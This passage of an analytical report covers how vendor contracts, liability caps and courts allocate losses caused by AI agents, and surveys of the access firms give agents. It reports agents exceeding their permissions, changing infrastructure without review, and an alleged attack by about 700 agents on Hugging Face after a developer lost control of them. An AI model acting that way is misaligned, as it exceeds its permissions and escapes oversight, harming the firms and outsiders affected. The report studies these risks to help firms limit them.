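| Substitute service, $250,000 | Open to argument | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the firm could recover | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The firm might recover more under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic excludes indirect and consequential losses "including" lost profits and data, so a customer could argue that lost data is excluded only when the loss is indirect. Even if that argument succeeded, the cap would limit the payment to $100,000.

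OpenAI's contract allows claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties. The liability cap still applies to those claims unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully. The January 2026 version keeps both the exclusion of indirect losses and the cap, according to ConductAtlas.

All three companies set the cap at twelve months' fees, but they count only fees the customer has already paid, so the cap can be lower than the yearly price. A firm that pays monthly on a $100,000 annual contract has paid $25,000 after three months, so it could recover at most 1.25% of a $2 million loss at that point. Salesforce also counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss. If a firm pays Salesforce $1 million a year, including $100,000 for agents, its cap for a loss caused by an agent may be $100,000.

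Fees are also a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. Model developers generally charge by the amount of text a model processes, so approving a $900,000 payment may cost no more than approving a $9 one. A firm can therefore have a very low liability cap for an agent that handles large sums.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to settle disputes by arbitration, a private alternative to court. A low liability cap can make even a good claim not worth pursuing. If a firm has a 30% chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $40,000 on the case, it would lose $10,000 on average by pursuing the claim.

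Vendors offer even less protection for products they have not fully released. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for such products to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud pays at most $25,000, or the contract's general cap if that is lower, and advises customers not to process personal data with them. None of the three vendors indemnifies customers for these products. A firm should therefore check whether its agent relies on a preview feature before counting on the ordinary cap.

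### Why agents cause the losses that contracts exclude

These exclusions come from contracts for software that people operate. If an accounting program stops working, an employee notices and does the work another way, so the firm loses little more than the value of the program. But an agent may act on a mistake before anyone notices, and the firm then loses sales, data or customers.

The law firm Clifford Chance's article *Agentic AI* (2026) lists losses that defective agents are likely to cause, including lost profit from a mispriced product, a database deleted by a coding agent, and customers who leave after an error. Contracts typically treat many of these losses as indirect or exclude them by name, so the customer may have to bear them even if it configured the agent correctly. Some countries bar vendors from excluding certain liabilities, such as liability for death or injury caused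 by negligence, but these laws will seldom help a firm whose agent has lost money.

Giving an agent more permissions can therefore increase both the size of a loss and the share of it that the contract excludes. If an agent can only read sales figures and gets one wrong, the firm may lose little more than the fee for the task. If the agent can also set prices, the same mistake can cost the firm weeks of profit, and the firm is unlikely to recover any of it.

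### Why vendors cover copyright but not actions

The main exception to these limits is intellectual property. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic all offered customers some protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) included its agent platform among the covered services if customers used released versions of certain Google models.

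Vendors have several reasons to make this promise but not a similar one about an agent's actions. The vendor chooses the training data, which the customer cannot inspect. Copyright lawsuits raise much the same questions for every customer. The vendor also wants to control the defense because losing one case could affect its whole business. If someone claims a service infringes their rights, OpenAI can obtain a license, change the service, or end the contract and refund unused fees.

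The losses an agent causes depend heavily on the permissions the customer gives it, so a vendor that promised to cover every loss would face the same moral hazard as an insurer that charged a flat premium.

OpenAI and Anthropic exempt their intellectual property indemnities from the liability cap, so either company might pay all of a $2 million copyright judgment. Salesforce makes no such exception, so a customer with $100,000 in fees could recover at most $100,000.

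These indemnities also have conditions that an agent can easily break. OpenAI does not cover output that the customer has modified or used with other companies' products. Agents often do both, for example by putting a generated image into an advertisement and publishing it through another company's software. Anthropic has a similar exception, but it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. A customer that publishes an infringing image through ordinary software therefore has a better argument for coverage under Anthropic's wording.

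Customers also indemnify vendors, which can add to the customers' losses. Under OpenAI's contract, a customer must cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI that relate to applications the customer has built on OpenAI's models. If the online shop built its own agent this way and someone harmed by the agent sued OpenAI, the shop would probably have to pay OpenAI's costs and damages, with no cap. Salesforce's contract limits what a customer could owe, because its cap applies to both sides' indemnities.

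### How common these terms are

In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article published through Stanford, Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with software subscription contracts in general.

| Term | AI vendors | Software subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
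| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor indemnifies intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Liability caps are only slightly more common among AI vendors, but warranties are much rarer. The figures imply that at least half of the AI contracts cap the vendor's liability but not the customer's.

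Mack reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability but doesn't give the amounts. The figure is often misread as the share that cap it at one month's fees. On a $100,000-a-year contract, a one-month cap would be about $8,300, or 0.4% of a $2 million loss.

The figures are a rough guide at best. Mack describes the data as a sampling of contracts and does not say how many came from AI vendors. The website stateofai.pages.dev dates the figures to March 2025, before Google Cloud introduced its terms for agents. Smaller vendors probably account for much of the sample, which may explain why the share offering an intellectual property indemnity seems low when so many large companies offer one. If a firm buys an agent from a small vendor that uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI's indemnity protects the vendor, and the firm has to check whether its own contract passes that protection on.

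### Who should bear the loss

Vendors can argue that the customer is better able to limit losses. The customer decides whether an agent can make payments and knows how much money is in the account. The vendor may not know whether its model is summarizing manuals or approving invoices, and it charges the same for both. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, it would need to raise prices for everyone, which would overcharge firms with low-risk agents, as a single insurance premium does.

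Customers can reply that they don't control the model. They cannot retrain it to resist prompt injection, and the vendor knows more about how often it fails. Clifford Chance says many contracts give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation, though the customer may have to explain the agent's behavior to a regulator. The vendor can also change the product. OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what its services can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

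Each argument is right about a different kind of loss. If a firm lets an agent pay any amount to any account and loses money, the firm could easily have contained the damage with a spending limit, which the vendor could not have set. If a model update makes a previously reliable agent misread invoices, the vendor could have tested the update once for all its customers. The standard contracts treat these two cases almost the same way.

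### What a firm can negotiate

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to control. It covers integrators, companies that build agents into a customer's systems using other companies' models. Under this approach, an integrator that chooses the model, configures the agent and designs its workflow should bear more of the risk than one that follows the customer's instructions.

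Suppose an integrator had set up the agent that paid $900,000 to a thief. The integrator should bear the loss if it forgot to block payments to new accounts, but the firm should bear it if it insisted on allowing those payments against the integrator's advice. If the model's developer had released an update that made the agent easier to fool, neither the firm nor the integrator may be at fault, and the developer's contract will limit what it pays. Mayer Brown therefore advises the firm and integrator to agree in advance who covers the rest of the loss. They also need logs that record the model version and the agent's permissions.

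A firm can also ask for a super cap, a higher limit for named risks such as data loss. Suppose the firm with the $100,000 contract has a 1% chance each year of the $2 million loss, and the vendor would pay up to the cap without dispute. Raising the cap to $1 million would lower the firm's expected loss from $19,000 to $10,000 a year and its CVaR95 from $380,000 to $200,000. If the firm counts 10% of CVaR95 as a cost, it should value the super cap at up to $27,000 a year. That is more than a quarter of the contract price, so a vendor might agree to the super cap for a higher fee.

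Performance guarantees are another option. Agents don't give the same result every time, so Mayer Brown suggests testing them on an agreed set of cases and setting a minimum score. If the contract requires 98% accuracy, an agent with a true accuracy of 96% will pass a 200-case test about one time in ten, but a 1,000-case test less than once in a thousand. The integrator should want a larger test too, because an agent that is truly 98% accurate will fail the 200-case test 37% of the time.

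Like Munich Re's guarantee, such a promise does little for a firm whose agent deletes a database. Bonuses can also encourage risk. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, the integrator earns $50 a month for every second it cuts from the average time a process takes. Removing human review is an easy way to save time, so the contract should deduct losses from the bonus or require the firm's consent before the agent gets more autonomy.

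The firm should also negotiate the right to test the agent. Salesforce forbids customers from using its services to monitor or benchmark the services' performance. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests themselves but not through a third party. OpenAI prohibits bypassing its safety measures, which a firm might do when it attacks its own agent to look for weaknesses. A customer that breaks this rule also loses its protection against OpenAI's claims for indirect losses.

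Some firms cannot negotiate better terms. Clifford Chance expects customers to negotiate more successfully over expensive or custom-built agents than over off-the-shelf tools. Mayer Brown warns that integrators' fees may be small compared with the possible harm and that neither side can model the risk well. For example, an integrator earning a $200,000 fee has good reason to refuse a $20 million liability, even if it controls most of the possible causes of harm.

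### Setting permissions under a cap

When a firm decides what its agent may do, it should count only the payment it can realistically expect from the vendor. For a single loss, that is

q × min(E, K)

where q is the chance that the claim succeeds, E the part of the loss that the contract doesn't exclude, and K the cap. For the deleted database under OpenAI's terms, E is at most $600,000 and K is $100,000. If the firm has a 20% chance of success, it can expect $20,000, or 1% of its $2 million loss. The firm should set the agent's permissions almost as if it had no claim against the vendor.

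The cap also leaves the firm with a strong reason to be careful. Suppose the online shop pays its vendor $60,000 a year and the vendor covers the shop's losses up to that amount, which is far more generous than the standard terms. In an average year, the shop would net $500,000 under full review, $760,000 with small refunds and $560,000 with full freedom. Allowing only small refunds is still the best option because the shop bears all losses above $60,000.

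A much higher cap could change that. If the vendor covered losses up to $400,000, the shop would net $820,000 by limiting the agent to small refunds and $900,000 by giving it full freedom, so the shop would choose full freedom at the vendor's expense. A vendor that agrees to a super cap should therefore write limits on the agent's permissions into the contract.

An agent's limits also have to allow for a single large loss. Suppose a firm can absorb $250,000 itself, has $500,000 of insurance that clearly covers its agent's payments, and has a contract that caps the vendor's liability at $100,000. The firm should stop the agent from paying out more than $750,000 before a person checks the account. This total excludes the vendor's $100,000 because the firm will probably not receive it.

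A spending limit does not help with a deletion or a data leak, where the loss has no fixed maximum. For those, the firm has to withhold the relevant permission, keep backups the agent cannot reach, or restrict how many records the agent can open.

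## What deploying firms owe to outsiders

A contract between a firm and its vendor does not bind a customer or bystander whom the agent harms. Suppose an accounting firm's agent sends $900,000 of a client's money to a thief, and the client sues the firm and wins $900,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000, the firm must pay at least $800,000 from its insurance or its own funds.

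The firm may not get even the $100,000. Outsiders such as suppliers who receive wrong orders, applicants whom an agent unfairly rejects and people whose data it misuses might sue. Clifford Chance warns that standard indemnities rarely cover an agent's acts. The law firm Honigman, in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, adds that a vendor may have no insurance to fund the indemnities it does give. A firm can ask to be named as an additional insured on the vendor's policy, but this helps only if the policy covers AI losses.

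An outsider still needs a legal claim, and the main routes differ in who can use them.

| Legal route | Who can claim | Main losses covered | Must the claimant prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A person or business that reasonably relied on a false statement | Financial loss | Yes |
| US employment discrimination law | Job applicants and employees | Lost jobs and pay | No, if a practice has an unjustified unequal effect |
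| General negligence | Anyone to whom the firm owes a duty of care | Injury, property damage and some financial losses | Yes |
| New EU product liability rules | Individuals only | Injury, and damage to private property or data | No, but the product must be defective |

### A chatbot's false statement

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. Another page of the website gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

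In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a misleading statement its chatbot made to a customer. A claimant in such a case must show that the firm owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, but the tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

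The chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada only answered questions, as far as the decision shows, and the tribunal still held the airline liable. An agent with read-only access can therefore create liability for the firm that deploys it. An agent may also repeat the same mistake with many customers. If 1,000 customers had the same claim as Moffatt, the damages would be about C$651,000.

Another firm might defend itself better than Air Canada did, and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada referred to contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether they would have protected the airline. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A firm with records of thorough testing might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

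### Discrimination claims that reach the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the US company Workday and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday argued that anti-discrimination laws did not cover a software vendor.

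In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the main federal discrimination claims against the software vendor Workday proceed. The laws behind those claims apply to an employer's "agents", in the older legal sense of people or companies that act on its behalf. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out. She had asked Workday about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges when its customers do not. If the law exempted vendors, apparently nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

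Employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, so an applicant may have claims against both the employer and the AI vendor. The liability cap in the contract between the two companies doesn't limit either claim. If the employer has promised to indemnify the vendor, as OpenAI requires of some customers, the vendor may also try to recover its costs from the employer.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law, ruling that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). No court has decided whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says its technology looks only at job qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

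The parties now dispute how many people the case should cover. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim for age discrimination, and on November 10 Workday asked Lin to break it up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also opposes the wider class action, arguing that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer configures the tools. The class-action hearing is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

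The agent's autonomy may affect the evidence in such cases. Lin treated rejections sent in the middle of the night as a sign that the decisions were automated. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants without review would find it hard to argue that a person made the decisions. Human review is only a partial defense, because applicants can bring a claim based on unequal effects without showing that the employer was careless. If 500 applicants each won $10,000 from an employer, a $100,000 payment from its vendor would cover 2% of the total.

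### Blaming the agent

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, enacted by AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to vendors and deploying firms, whether the claimant is a person or a business.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make firms liable for everything their agents do, and anyone who sues still needs a legal claim such as negligence. California already held people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

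The accounting firm therefore could not defend itself against its client by arguing that the agent chose to pay the thief, but it could blame a faulty update from the vendor. Blaming the vendor might not reduce what the firm first has to pay, because in California a claimant can generally collect all of a financial loss from any one of the defendants at fault. If a jury found the vendor 40% at fault, the firm might have to pay the client the full $900,000 and then seek $360,000 from the vendor, whose contract might limit the payment to $100,000.

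### The EU's rules for defective products

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must show that a defect caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is likely.

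Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for those purposes. A person whose agent deletes family photos might therefore have a claim, but a firm could not claim for a deleted order database. The accounting firm's client could not claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover discrimination by itself.

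Most claims will be against manufacturers, but a deploying firm can count as one if it puts its own name on an agent or substantially modifies it. A shop that offers customers a shopping agent under its own brand could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, and its terms of sale could not exclude or limit that liability.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes for a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no vendor can promise complete protection against prompt injection, so courts will have to decide whether vulnerability to it is a defect. The directive gives manufacturers a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this is little help with prompt injection, which is already well known.

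### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI will test whether a developer is liable when its agents harm an outsider. The state sued on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

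OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

The state bases its case on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not negligence. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be $400,000. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted one violation per user for each defendant,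 the penalties would be $5 billion.

This case has limited relevance to deploying firms because OpenAI was running its own experimental models. But the state's main argument, that OpenAI knew of a danger and failed to contain it, could also apply to a firm that gives a customer service agent too much access.

### Permissions as evidence of care

In a negligence case, a court may ask whether narrower access was cheap and available. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this test in 1947. A defendant is careless if

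B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

Suppose an online shop's agent can open every customer's record but needs only the record of the customer it is serving. Narrower access would cost the shop $10,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%. A leak would cost customers $4 million, so narrower access would prevent $36,000 of expected harm a year, and the shop would look careless without it. If narrower access also prevented $100,000 of useful work a year, the shop could reasonably defend keeping the broader access. A firm that has measured the value of the work lost to a restriction can use that measurement as evidence in its defense.

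The same test supports the middle level of freedom in the earlier shop example. Letting the agent pay small refunds saves more than it adds in expected losses, but dropping the remaining reviews does not. When others bore 80% of the losses, the shop still gained $24,000 a year from dropping those reviews, while the others lost another $224,000. If the others were customers who could recover even 11% of that extra loss from the shop, the shop would no longer gain anything.

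Courts don't have to use Hand's formula. Juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done, and they can also consider what the firm knew. Six national cyber agencies have warned against giving agents broad access, and OpenAI tells customers in its terms to supervise them, so a firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a prompt injection. Its approval records could also hurt its case if they show reviewers accepting every request within seconds.

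A claimant may also use a firm's risk calculations as evidence. If they include only the losses the firm expects to bear itself, the claimant's lawyer can argue that the firm knew its agent endangered customers and ignored their losses. The firm should therefore compare the value it would lose by restricting the agent with the harm to everyone that each restriction would prevent.

### The price of a permission when the law is unsettled

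For one kind of harm to outsiders, the expected yearly cost to the firm is

p × [F + g(D − R)]

where p is the probability of a claim, F the firm's legal costs, g the chance that it loses, D the damages, and R what it then recovers from insurers and the vendor. A permission can raise p by making harm more likely, D by exposing more people, and g by making the firm look careless.

The law is too unsettled for a reliable estimate of g. Mobley's case has not reached a decision on the merits, AB 316 is less than a year old, and nobody has yet won damages under the new EU rules. Past awards are also a poor guide to D. Trout and colleagues point to wrongful death suits over AI in 2025 and 2026, so Moffatt's C$650.88 is little help in estimating what a firm could owe today.

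A firm can still work out whether its decision depends on the legal question. Suppose every leak from the shop's agent leads to a claim with $200,000 in legal costs and $4 million in damages, and the shop would recover $600,000 if it lost. With narrow access, the chance of a claim is 0.1% a year and the shop, which can show that it took care, has a 20% chance of losing. Its expected cost is $880 a year. With wide access, the chance of a claim is 1%, and the expected cost depends on how a court would view the shop's choice:

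| Chance of losing with wide access | Expected yearly cost | Increase over narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8,800 | $7,920 |
| 70% | $25,800 | $24,920 |

Wide access saves the shop $10,000 a year, which is more than the average losses it adds at 20% but less than those at 70%. If the shop also counts 10% of CVaR95 as a cost, to account for bad years, wide access costs another $15,840 even at 20%. The total of $23,760 exceeds the savings, so the shop should choose narrow access whichever figure is right.

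## What access firms actually give their agents

Most large firms seem to give their agents more access than the work requires. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, only 33% of respondents said new agents receive just the access their task requires, according to TechInformed. Another 38% said new agents receive broad access, which their firm reviews periodically. The 202 respondents made IT or security decisions at firms with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents.

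In the same survey, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than needed, so at least 61% were confident without following least privilege for new agents. Some may trim the access later, and others may feel confident because they have a policy, whether or not anyone enforces it. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) quotes Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, as saying that such confidence usually measures "compliance, not cyber".

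EMA ran the survey for Cequence, which sells protection for agents. Most surveys on this subject have sponsors that sell access controls or monitoring, and these companies gain when firms worry about their agents. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance ran three of the surveys discussed here, but the sponsor helped write the questions for each one.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, an access-control company, paid for it. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked a different question in telephone interviews with 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025. It found that 70% give AI systems more access than a person doing the same job would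 get, though 51% said only slightly more.

### Why incident rates run from 13% to 88%

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. By contrast, IBM (2025), which studies only breached organizations, found that 13% of them had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. The share among all organizations is probably lower.

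Several other surveys fall in between. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for Zenity, an agent-security company. The Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) surveyed 418 in January 2026 for Token Security, which sells similar products. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) asked 292 executives in March 2026 whether they had had "any AI-related security issues or close calls". VentureBeat, a news outlet that doesn't sell access controls, surveyed 107 firms in June.

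| Survey | What it counted | Incidents only | With suspected incidents or near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Breaches of AI models or applications | 13% | |
| TechInformed, on EMA | Agents acting out of scope | 29% | 65% |
| Teleport | AI-related incidents | 35% | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Security incidents involving an agent | 47% | |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Agent-related incidents | 65% | |
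| VentureBeat | Agent security incidents | | 54% |
| Okta | AI-related security issues | | 58% |
| Gravitee | Security or privacy incidents involving an agent | | 88% |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. EMA's figure more than doubles when it includes near misses, which are problems a firm caught before they did material harm. A survey by the identity-software company FusionAuth also reaches 88%, but only by adding the 23% with near misses to the 65% with confirmed incidents, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

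The respondents also differ. The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys in the table are only a few months apart, and the gap between 47% and 65% is too large to be chance. A change in wording or in who answered is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in incidents. It is also unclear which respondents Gravitee's 88% came from. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes a December 2025 survey of 750 technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom, but Shadow AI Watch notes that Gravitee's report also drew on a separate group of 919 people.

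The Zenity survey also found that at 53% of organizations, agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceeded their intended permissions, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Only 8% said this never happened, and Zenity's chief executive turned this into a claim that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". An agent cannot exceed a permission that software enforces, so respondents were probably describing actions that the software allowed but the firm had not intended.

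A firm can't get the incident frequency it needs for pricing from any of these percentages, because that frequency also depends on how many agents it runs. If each agent had a 1% chance of an incident per year, a firm with 10 agents would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident that year, and a firm with 100 would have a 63% chance.

Severity is just as unclear. EMA's "measurable impact" could mean lost data, lost money, disruption or damage to a firm's reputation, and the survey does not separate these. In the Token Security survey, 35% reported financial losses. If that means 35% of those with incidents, about 23% of all respondents lost money through an agent within a year. By comparison, Coalition's policyholders made cyber insurance claims of any kind at a rate of 1.54% a year. The surveyed firms may be larger, which could explain some of the gap, but many of their losses were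 probably too small to claim for or not covered by their policies.

### The 76% and 17% finding

Teleport, which sells identity and access software, also published a finding in February 2026 that seems to show the harm excess access does. Of the organizations whose AI had more access than it needed, 76% had experienced or suspected an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what the task required. Teleport (2026) claimed in its headline that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher rate.

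Teleport does not report the sizes of the two groups, but the overall rate of 59% implies about 146 over-privileged organizations and 59 others. The 17% therefore represents only about ten organizations, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 29%. Even 29% is far below 76%, so chance does not explain the gap.

Differences in how much the organizations use AI might explain the gap. A firm that uses AI heavily will tend to connect it to more systems and have more incidents. Teleport says heavier use is the likely reason that financial services had the highest incident rate, at 84%. Differences between sectors can't explain the whole gap, because even media and entertainment, the sector with the lowest rate, had a rate of 36%. But Teleport does not compare firms that use AI to the same extent.

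Hindsight could also contribute. Teleport asked about access and incidents in the same interview, and a firm often discovers that an agent had too much access by investigating what went wrong. The results imply that about 111 of the 121 organizations with incidents called their AI over-privileged, compared with 35 of the 84 without. If both groups had originally been equally likely to say so, about 60 organizations would have had to change their minds after an incident.

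An effect that strong is unlikely, and an agent can only do damage that its permissions allow, so excess access probably causes some of the incidents. The survey can't show how many, and a firm that halved its agent's permissions could not use the 4.5-to-1 ratio to predict its savings. Teleport also didn't measure the work that restrictions prevent, although it recommends least privilege as the "highest-ROI intervention".

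Another result from the same interviews shows why such comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Organizations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. FusionAuth similarly found that the firms that felt most prepared reported the most incidents. The confident firms' rates are probably higher because they use AI more or look harder for problems, not because confidence causes incidents.

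IBM's figures on access controls need a comparison group too. In its 2026 study, 92% of the firms that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for AI (Joos, 2026). If 90% of the firms without such an incident also had inadequate controls, the 92% figure would be almost no evidence of what controls prevent.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Records of what people do with their access avoid some of these problems. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study by the access-control software vendor Oso and the data-security company Cyera, covers 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. The workers used 4% of those permissions over 90 days.

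The study measured people's permissions, not agents'. Its findings matter for agents because a firm may let an agent work through an employee's account, which gives the agent all of that employee's permissions. Oso says most companies do this by default, but the study did not test that.

The 96% figure for unused permissions is also a poor guide to what such an agent would inherit. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and that those workers used 17% of their permissions. If all workers held the same number of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7%, not 4%, so the headline figure seems to mix different measures. Much of the unused access belongs to accounts that nobody opened. An agent is more likely to take over an account that someone uses, where 83% of the permissions go unused.

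Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it once, so someone who is allowed to read 1,000 documents and reads one counts as having used it fully. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach, and an agent with the same account could read the other 91%. Some of the unused access is still necessary. An accountant who closes the books once a year may not need the permission to do so in a given 90 days.

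Unused access is common in automated systems too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software, had more access than they needed. Tenable (2026), which sells security software, examined its customers' cloud systems and found that 18% of organizations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. That is far below the 70% in Teleport's survey, but it covers only one route to excess access, on Amazon's cloud.

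A firm that weighed value against risk would remove most unused permissions, because removing them prevents no work. An agent's needs are harder to predict than a script's, so a firm might reasonably leave it some spare access, but that seems unlikely to justify giving an account permissions that mostly go unused.

### How freely agents act

Firms appear to limit what agents do more carefully than what they can access. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in production or in trials. Among the systems with an answer, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance.

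The interviewed teams described many of the restrictions discussed earlier. One agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others work in a sandbox until their changes pass a set of checks. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data, so limits on their actions do not stop them from reaching valuable information. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, so the teams they studied may be more careful than those at most firms. They collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents have become more capable since.

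For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible.

Anthropic sells the models behind these agents, so it has a commercial interest in these reassuring figures, opposite to that of the survey sponsors. It acknowledges that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. It also counted actions rather than agents. Coding agents make many small edits, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, so a payments agent that takes a few risky actions would hardly affect the average.

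Incidents can be frequent even when few actions are dangerous. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones daily. If one action in 100,000 caused an incident, the same agent would cause three or four incidents a year, and its firm would answer yes in every survey in the table.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 53% of firms said they let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. Another 24% had people involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. When an agent goes beyond its scope, only 11% block the action automatically, while 38% ask a person to approve it, so an inattentive reviewer can let it through. In Teleport's survey, 43% said that at least once a month AI changed their infrastructure without human review, and 7% did not know how often this happened.

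### Signs that firms weigh value against risk

Some firms give up value to reduce risk. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they chose simpler, less capable designs because they could control them. Several released agents to their own employees first, since mistakes inside the firm do less harm and experts are there to notice them. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents.

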